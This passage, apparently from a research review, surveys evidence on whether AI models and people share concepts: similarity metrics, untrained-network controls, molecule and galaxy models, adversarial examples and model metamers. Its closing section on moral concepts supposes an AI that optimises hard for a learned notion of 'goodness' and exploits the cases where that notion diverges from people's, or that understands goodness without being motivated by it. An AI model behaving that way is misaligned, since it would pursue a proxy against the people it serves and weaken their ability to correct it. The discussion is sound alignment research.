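More recent models still respond differently from people across a wide range of tasks. *CogGym* (2026) tested AI models on a large collection of experiments on human cognition, not just on similarity. On text, the answers of Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for 55% of the variation in people's average answers, and those of GPT-5.2 for 51%, compared with 93% for a human reference. On images, the figures were 45%, 47% and 95%. These numbers don't measure shared concepts directly, because a model might give human-like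 similarity judgements but differ from people on other tasks.

Agreement seems to weaken when researchers compare whole patterns of similarity instead of single answers. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models judged sentences, including sarcasm and recent slang. GPT-4 came closest to people's individual judgements. When the study compared patterns of similarity using representational similarity analysis (RSA), the models' agreement with people was lower, and it was also lower than people's agreement with one another.

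Most of the other evidence comes from English speakers recruited online and concerns common, concrete objects. As an exception, Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words. Contested concepts may be harder to match because people differ more about them. For example, Marti and colleagues found that people differ more about politicians than about animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human similarity structures may vary between cultures, and that a model which matched human judgements perfectly would copy their flaws. If people have several distinct versions of a concept such as "harm", a model that learned the average of their judgements might not share any of those versions.

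## Experiments on what causes the agreement and where it breaks

Most of the models in these comparisons learned from text and pictures that people made, have similar designs, and were trained for similar goals. Any of these could explain why the models agree with one another and with people. Comparing finished models rarely shows which explanation is right, so some researchers change one condition at a time and check whether the agreement remains.

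### Four explanations and how to separate them

The most hopeful explanation is that networks agree because the world has a structure and they all learn it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites networks that learned similar representations despite training on different image collections, with different objectives, or on text rather than pictures. It argues that if a network's internal structure mainly reflects its data, studying networks may amount to studying the data and its source, which for text is people. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* is less hopeful, arguing that models are converging on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories.

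| Explanation | Experiment that would isolate it | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Train networks with different designs and goals on data that people neither made nor selected | They still agree |
| Human-made data | Keep the design and goal, and replace human-made data with other data | Agreement falls |
| Similar design | Keep the data and goal, and change the design | Agreement falls |
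| Similar goals | Keep the data and design, and change what the network has to predict | Agreement falls |

More than one of these explanations could be right, since two networks might need both similar data and similar goals to agree. No one can do the first experiment perfectly, because someone has to choose what to record and which instrument to use.

*Representation biases* (2025) raises the possibility that systems agree mainly about the easiest features. These can dominate every system's representations, and therefore the similarity scores, even when other features matter more to what the systems do. The paper also allows a more optimistic reading, in which only a few kinds of representation are efficient to compute or likely to result from training.

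### Agreement before any training

Untrained networks have random weights, so anything they have in common must come from their design and their inputs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared all 91 pairs of models. CKA averaged 0.864 for untrained versions of the models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap at *k* = 5 was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 against 0.435, with about 0.006 expected by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared design and the shared statistics of language.

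Networks with random weights can agree about which questions are alike without having learned anything. Suppose a network gives every word a random list of numbers and represents a question by the average of its words' lists. Questions with many words in common will have similar averages, whatever the random numbers are, so two such networks would agree. An untrained control can detect this kind of agreement. Calibration by shuffling would not remove it, because it depends on both networks receiving the same questions.

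The result shows that a high score between two trained language models is not enough to establish that they learned to agree, but it does not show that their agreement is left over from before training. Untrained networks might group questions by shared words, while trained ones group them by subject. If the trained networks differed somewhat in how they grouped subjects, they would score lower than the untrained ones, but their remaining agreement would be about subject, which neither could detect before training. Usama and Chang's explanation implies that a trained network should still resemble its own untrained version, which researchers could check directly.

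Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Usama and Chang do not state which layers the 0.612 comes from, and they report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, both above the untrained average. They did not correct CKA for width. They attribute the first layer's CKA of 0.000 to the models' different vocabularies, but it could also result from taking each representation at the last word of the prompt. If every prompt ended with the same word, the first layer would represent all 800 questions identically, leaving no differences between them to compare.

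Other untrained controls gave the opposite result. Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks, and Raugel and colleagues found that training tripled a vision model's average match to the brain. So untrained networks can agree with each other more than trained ones do and still have less in common with people.

Usama and Chang also found that agreement was concentrated in early processing. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models take in a question in similar ways but reason about it differently. This may be right, but 0.274 does not fit easily with the CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. Late layers also prepare each model's own output, so they could differ even if the reasoning did not. Murphy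 and Brostow compared directions tied to particular output words and found strong agreement between model families in late layers.

The models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, whereas other questions allow several methods. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and would need to test it on other subjects, such as formal logic. But the main finding counts against treating agreement as a sign of truth, because models can be alike on questions they get wrong.

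### Changing the data, the goal or the design

In one experiment in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and varied the proportion of training examples that the two networks shared, from none to all. CKA generally rose with the overlap, both for image classifiers and for small language models. Even the networks with no examples in common learned from the same collection, so the experiment does not show what happens when the data come from different sources.

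To vary only the goal, they made pictures that each contained a coloured digit and a shape. Both networks saw the same pictures, but one might have to name the shape and the other the digit. In an intermediate condition, one had to name the shape and digit, and the other the shape and colour. In the last condition, both had to name the shape, digit and colour. The more the two goals overlapped, the more alike the networks were. A network's goal can therefore change its similarity structure even when the data and design stay the same, as the players' goals did in the pixel game.

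Li, Vu and colleagues compared the causes by calculating how well the amount of overlap predicted the CKA score. On this measure, shared data scored 0.360, shared goals 0.566 and both together 0.747. These numbers measure how reliably similarity follows overlap, not how large each effect is, so a tiny but perfectly regular effect could score highly. The figure for goals also comes from a different set of images than the other two. Both networks in a pair always had the same design, so we cannot tell from these experiments how much design matters.

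Among large vision models, the training goal also seems to matter more than the design. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 models on 23 image collections to test whether two models that are relatively alike on one collection, such as photographs of flowers, are also relatively alike on another, such as medical images. Across pairs of collections, the correlation between these similarities averaged 0.756. It was highest among models that had learned from images without labels, and lowest between models trained to name objects and models trained to match images with captions. Design and size made less difference. But the goals were not randomly assigned. For example, only the caption-matching models had learned from the very largest collections, so some of the apparent effect could come from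 the data.

Ciernik and colleagues also found that many pairs of models classified ImageNet images accurately despite having quite different representations. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, accurate models consistently had similar representations. This may be because varied photographs can be classified in several ways. For example, a network can recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, while telling one flower from another leaves fewer options. If so, training on a task makes models agree only to the extent that the task has few good solutions.

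*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that design affects how similar language models' representations are. Three models that process text from left to right had a higher CKA with one another than any of them had with FLAN-T5, whose encoder uses the words on both sides of each word. Neighbour overlap did not separate FLAN-T5 from the other three. FLAN-T5 was also trained differently, so the paper leaves open whether design is the cause.

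World models, which predict what will happen next in an environment given an action, show the effect of a shared goal more clearly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained several for simulated tasks such as steering through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope. Each had a fixed vision network that turned the scene into numbers and a predictor trained to output the next scene's numbers. The vision networks differed, but the predictors all had the same design. Neighbour overlap between the predictors usually fell when training began and often rose again as it continued. If the predictors agreed only because their vision networks did, their overlap should have stayed close to that of the vision networks, so learning to predict the same environment had apparently produced some new agreement.

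The agreement did not extend to one model, whose vision network was a ResNet, an older design that processes images with small repeated filters. The others all used transformers. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in design. However, the ResNet model was also much worse at some of the tasks. It succeeded at pushing the block 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the others, so it may have differed because it had not learned the environment well. These experiments also still depend on human data, because all the vision networks had already been trained on ordinary images.

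### Models of molecules and galaxies

Comparing scientific models comes closer to isolating the structure of the world. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of which learned from molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a line of symbols (ethanol is "CCO"), and others take the position of every atom. People invented the notation, but they did not decide which molecules have similar energies.

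Models with these different inputs still arranged small molecules in partly similar ways. Their agreement, measured with a version of CKA limited to near neighbours, was higher than any that researchers had found between language and vision models. Models of protein sequences and models of protein shapes agreed nearly twice as strongly as the small-molecule models that agreed most. Among models that predict the energy of a material, more accurate models were more similar to the most accurate one. These results are some of the best evidence that agreement can come from the world, because neither captions nor human categories connect the two kinds of input.

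But the training data still had a strong influence. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models on materials like those in the training data, models with different designs and the same training data were more alike than models with the same design and different data. On larger molecules unlike most of the training data, nearly all the models performed poorly, and their representations contained similar, limited information and grouped by design instead of by training data. As with the questions that most language models got wrong, agreement could mean that the models were missing the same things, so a similarity score is easier to interpret alongside a measure of how well the models perform.

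MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but had little in common with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. But it also learned from energies calculated with a different approximation to quantum mechanics, whereas nearly all the materials models used variants of a single one. The other models may therefore agree partly because their training data used similar approximations, and not only because they learned the same physics.

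Astronomy offers another test, because people did not arrange the galaxies. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, gave pictures of galaxies from several telescopes to models mostly trained on everyday images. They also used spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Larger models generally contained more information about a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation and its redshift, which measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. Neighbour overlap rose with this information, but CKA did not. The inputs are far removed from human categories, but those categories still influenced most of the models, because earlier training had shaped which visual features they respond to.

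*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether this kind of agreement is useful. It used 36 models to compare representations of the same galaxies in different surveys. In all 139 comparisons, neighbours agreed more than expected by chance somewhere in the network. Larger models did not agree more. Most of the agreement remained after the effects of brightness, colour and redshift were removed.

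They also trained a simple linear predictor of redshift on one survey and applied it to another. Within a survey, it explained about half of the variation in redshift (*R*² = 0.503). Across surveys, *R*² was negative every time, with a median of −1.43, so the predictions were worse than giving every galaxy the average redshift. Two maps can agree about which galaxies are neighbours and still fail this test. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 1, 2 and 3, and their positions on a line are 1, 2 and 3 in one survey's map but 3, 4 and 5 in the other's. All the distances match, but a predictor that learned from the first map that redshift equals position will be 2 too high for every galaxy in the second. The squared errors total 12 and the squared differences from the average redshift total 2, so *R*² is 1 − 12/2 = −5.

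As the example suggests, the failure does not prove that the representations contain different physics. A constant shift would be easy to correct with a few known galaxies, but Duraphe and colleagues allowed no such correction because they wanted to test whether a predictor would transfer unchanged. In the comparisons between images, the same trained network processed both surveys. The neighbours' agreement therefore shows that the two telescopes recorded overlapping information, but it is much weaker evidence about whether different learners would converge.

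The lesson about transfer may matter more for alignment. A safety researcher might find the direction in one model's representations that separates honest statements from lies and want to use it in another model. It might not work there, even if statements have similar neighbours in both models. The researcher would need examples of honesty and lying in the second model to test the direction and probably to refit it.

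### Inputs that separate people from models

Nearly all the comparisons so far used naturally occurring inputs, such as photographs and sentences. Two concepts can agree on all of these and differ on other inputs, just as green and grue agree on every emerald seen before 2050. Researchers have therefore constructed inputs to look for such differences.

Adversarial examples are the best-known case of this agreement breaking. Someone makes a small change to a picture of an apple, barely visible to people, and an image classifier confidently labels it a toaster. The classifier must be recognising toasters partly by something in that faint pattern, which people don't associate with toasters. Its groupings matched people's on ordinary photographs because the pattern and toasters usually appeared together in them.

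Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, approached the problem from the other side. Instead of a small change that alters a network's answer, they looked for large changes that the network does not register. A network that only added two numbers would treat (3, 5) and (8, 0) as the same input. Real networks also discard information, and the method finds out what:

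1. Show the network a natural image and record the activity in one of its layers.
2. Start again from random noise and adjust the pixels until the activity in that layer is nearly the same as before.
3. Ask people what the new image shows.

If people and the network ignored the same things, people would recognise the new image. They chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For early layers, people could often recognise the image. For the last layers, they did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, including some that ranked near the top at the time for predicting brain activity. It also happened with networks trained without labels and with networks that recognise spoken words.

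Feather and colleagues found that other networks often failed to recognise the images too, and that how well those networks did predicted how well people would do. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. This counts against a strong claim of convergence, because the networks had learned to name the same objects from similar photographs and still differed in which images they treated as equivalent. Some changes to training made the images more recognisable. According to a summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the most effective was adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered to cause errors. None of the changes closed the gap with people.

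*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tried matching several networks at once. If each network has its own peculiarities, an image that matches four of them should depend more on what they share. For late layers of convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, this produced recognisable images where matching a single network had not. It did not work for ordinary transformers, and transformers with adversarial training gave natural-looking images that were still hard to recognise. Other networks scored how recognisable the images were, so we don't yet know whether people would recognise them as well. But the results for convolutional networks suggest that what several learners have in common can be more human-like than what any one of them has learned.

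The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Stanislav Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required the same answer at every scale. The classifiers became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered so that the classifier saw a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white areas became snow. An elephant altered to pass as a dinosaur turned green and grew spikes. The essay concludes that internet photographs can lead a network to human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if its design also makes it consistent across scales.

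Someone who believes in natural abstractions could instead conclude that the extra requirement helped the network find a feature of the world that it had previously missed. A feature that appears at every resolution is present in many parts of the data, which is close to the redundancy that defines a natural latent. The experiment cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because human vision has to meet the same requirement when people recognise an elephant both near and far away.

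People almost never encounter an image that looks like noise to them but is classified as an apple by a network. Such disagreements matter when something searches for them. An attacker may do so deliberately, and so may a system that maximizes its score on a learned measure of what people want. An image optimized for a standard classifier's apple score does not look much like an apple to us.

### Convergent or natural?

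*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay published in May 2026, offers an explanation that fits this mixture of agreement and failure. It compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from different-looking ancestors because they all had to move quickly through water and all had a spine. Squid hunt in the same sea without a spine and have a completely different shape. The essay proposes that learners likewise arrive at the same concepts when they have similar surroundings, similar pressures and a limited range of solutions. On this view, the agreement is real and useful, but it may disappear if the design, the training or the strength of optimisation changes.

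Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation always uses resources, so every learner benefits from short descriptions, such as treating an apple as one object instead of listing its atoms. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, cause and effect, and some rough notion of an object. Concepts that depend more on human life require a learner to share more conditions with us. The essay predicts that aliens would also have concepts of solid objects, containers, paths and tools if they lived at about our scale and acted in similar surroundings, and of chairs, money and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

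In the discussion under the essay, a defender of natural abstractions replied that only two pressures matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory. Nearly every capable learner faces both. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if learners had to share more than that. Learners with different senses might have some concepts of their own, but they should still share many. The contrast with body shapes is also open to question. Sharks and dolphins converged on similar shapes because of how water flows, so explaining the agreement by shared pressures still depends on what the world is like.

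The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much learners must share. The experiments with coloured digits show that different goals can produce different similarities, and the materials models show that different data can too. These results fit the convergent hypothesis better. But the networks were small or narrow, and one trained only to name shapes is under little pressure to be good at anything else, so the results are still compatible with natural abstractions. When agreement fails, supporters of the natural hypothesis can attribute the failure to too little capability, so to make their hypothesis testable they have to say in advance how capable learners must be. Supporters of the convergent hypothesis can attribute the failure to different pressures, so they have to say in advance which pressures matter for which concepts.

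Another reader connected the dispute to the choice of features. Things form a cluster only relative to some way of measuring them. For example, a very dark red and a very dark green are almost identical if we describe them by their amounts of red, green and blue, since both are nearly black, but their hues are a third of the colour circle apart. The reader argued that natural abstractions seem to need one correct way of measuring, while the convergent hypothesis only needs different learners to measure in similar ways, for whatever reason. A defender answered that information theory avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on distances. That answer works when we relabel or stretch a single measurement, but the information that parts share still depends on how we divide the data into parts, as the example of the two coin reports showed.

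### The case of moral concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses moral concepts to show why the question matters. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model from Anthropic, acquired a general concept of goodness, and perhaps a natural one. If the concept is natural, other capable systems should acquire it too, and it should remain accurate when a system relies on it heavily. Handing important decisions to such systems would then be less dangerous. Correcting them would even be risky, because people might train them away from goodness and towards narrower aims.

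If the concept is only convergent, the model could agree with people about goodness in very many cases and still differ in others, as image classifiers do with apples. A system that tried hard to produce as much "goodness" as possible would tend to find the cases where the two concepts differ. The essay gives this as a reason to worry about heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to obtain high scores, and to be cautious about handing over control. Its writer does not claim to know whether the concept is only convergent.

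The reader who defended natural abstractions guessed that many kinds of agent would not reach the human concept of goodness, though it might be natural for a system whose task is to predict people. Another reader suggested that human morality suits intelligent primates who live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so intelligent insects with a different social life might not share it. Someone else objected that this concerns motives and not concepts, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic. This is a good objection, but it raises a worry about AI, because a model could also have an accurate concept of goodness without being motivated by it.

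None of this evidence comes from measurements of moral concepts. The essay uses pictures of apples, clouds and elephants, and the experiments described above used photographs, molecules, galaxies and simulated mazes. The closest experiment was Usama and Chang's study, which asked models about popular misconceptions and found them more alike on the questions that most of them got wrong. Those questions test whether models give true answers, which is different from whether they share our concept of honesty.

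Researchers could adapt the existing methods by asking people and several models to compare cases such as a broken promise, a tactful omission and a lie told to protect someone, then checking whether the models group them as people do. To find out whether human writing explains any agreement, they would have to vary how much moral discussion the training text contained, as Li, Vu and colleagues varied the images their networks shared. Even a close match on familiar cases would not resolve the essay's worry, because both hypotheses predict it. Researchers would learn more from an experiment like Feather and colleagues', in which they searched for new situations that a model represents as almost identical to an honest act, then asked people whether the behavior in those situations is honest.
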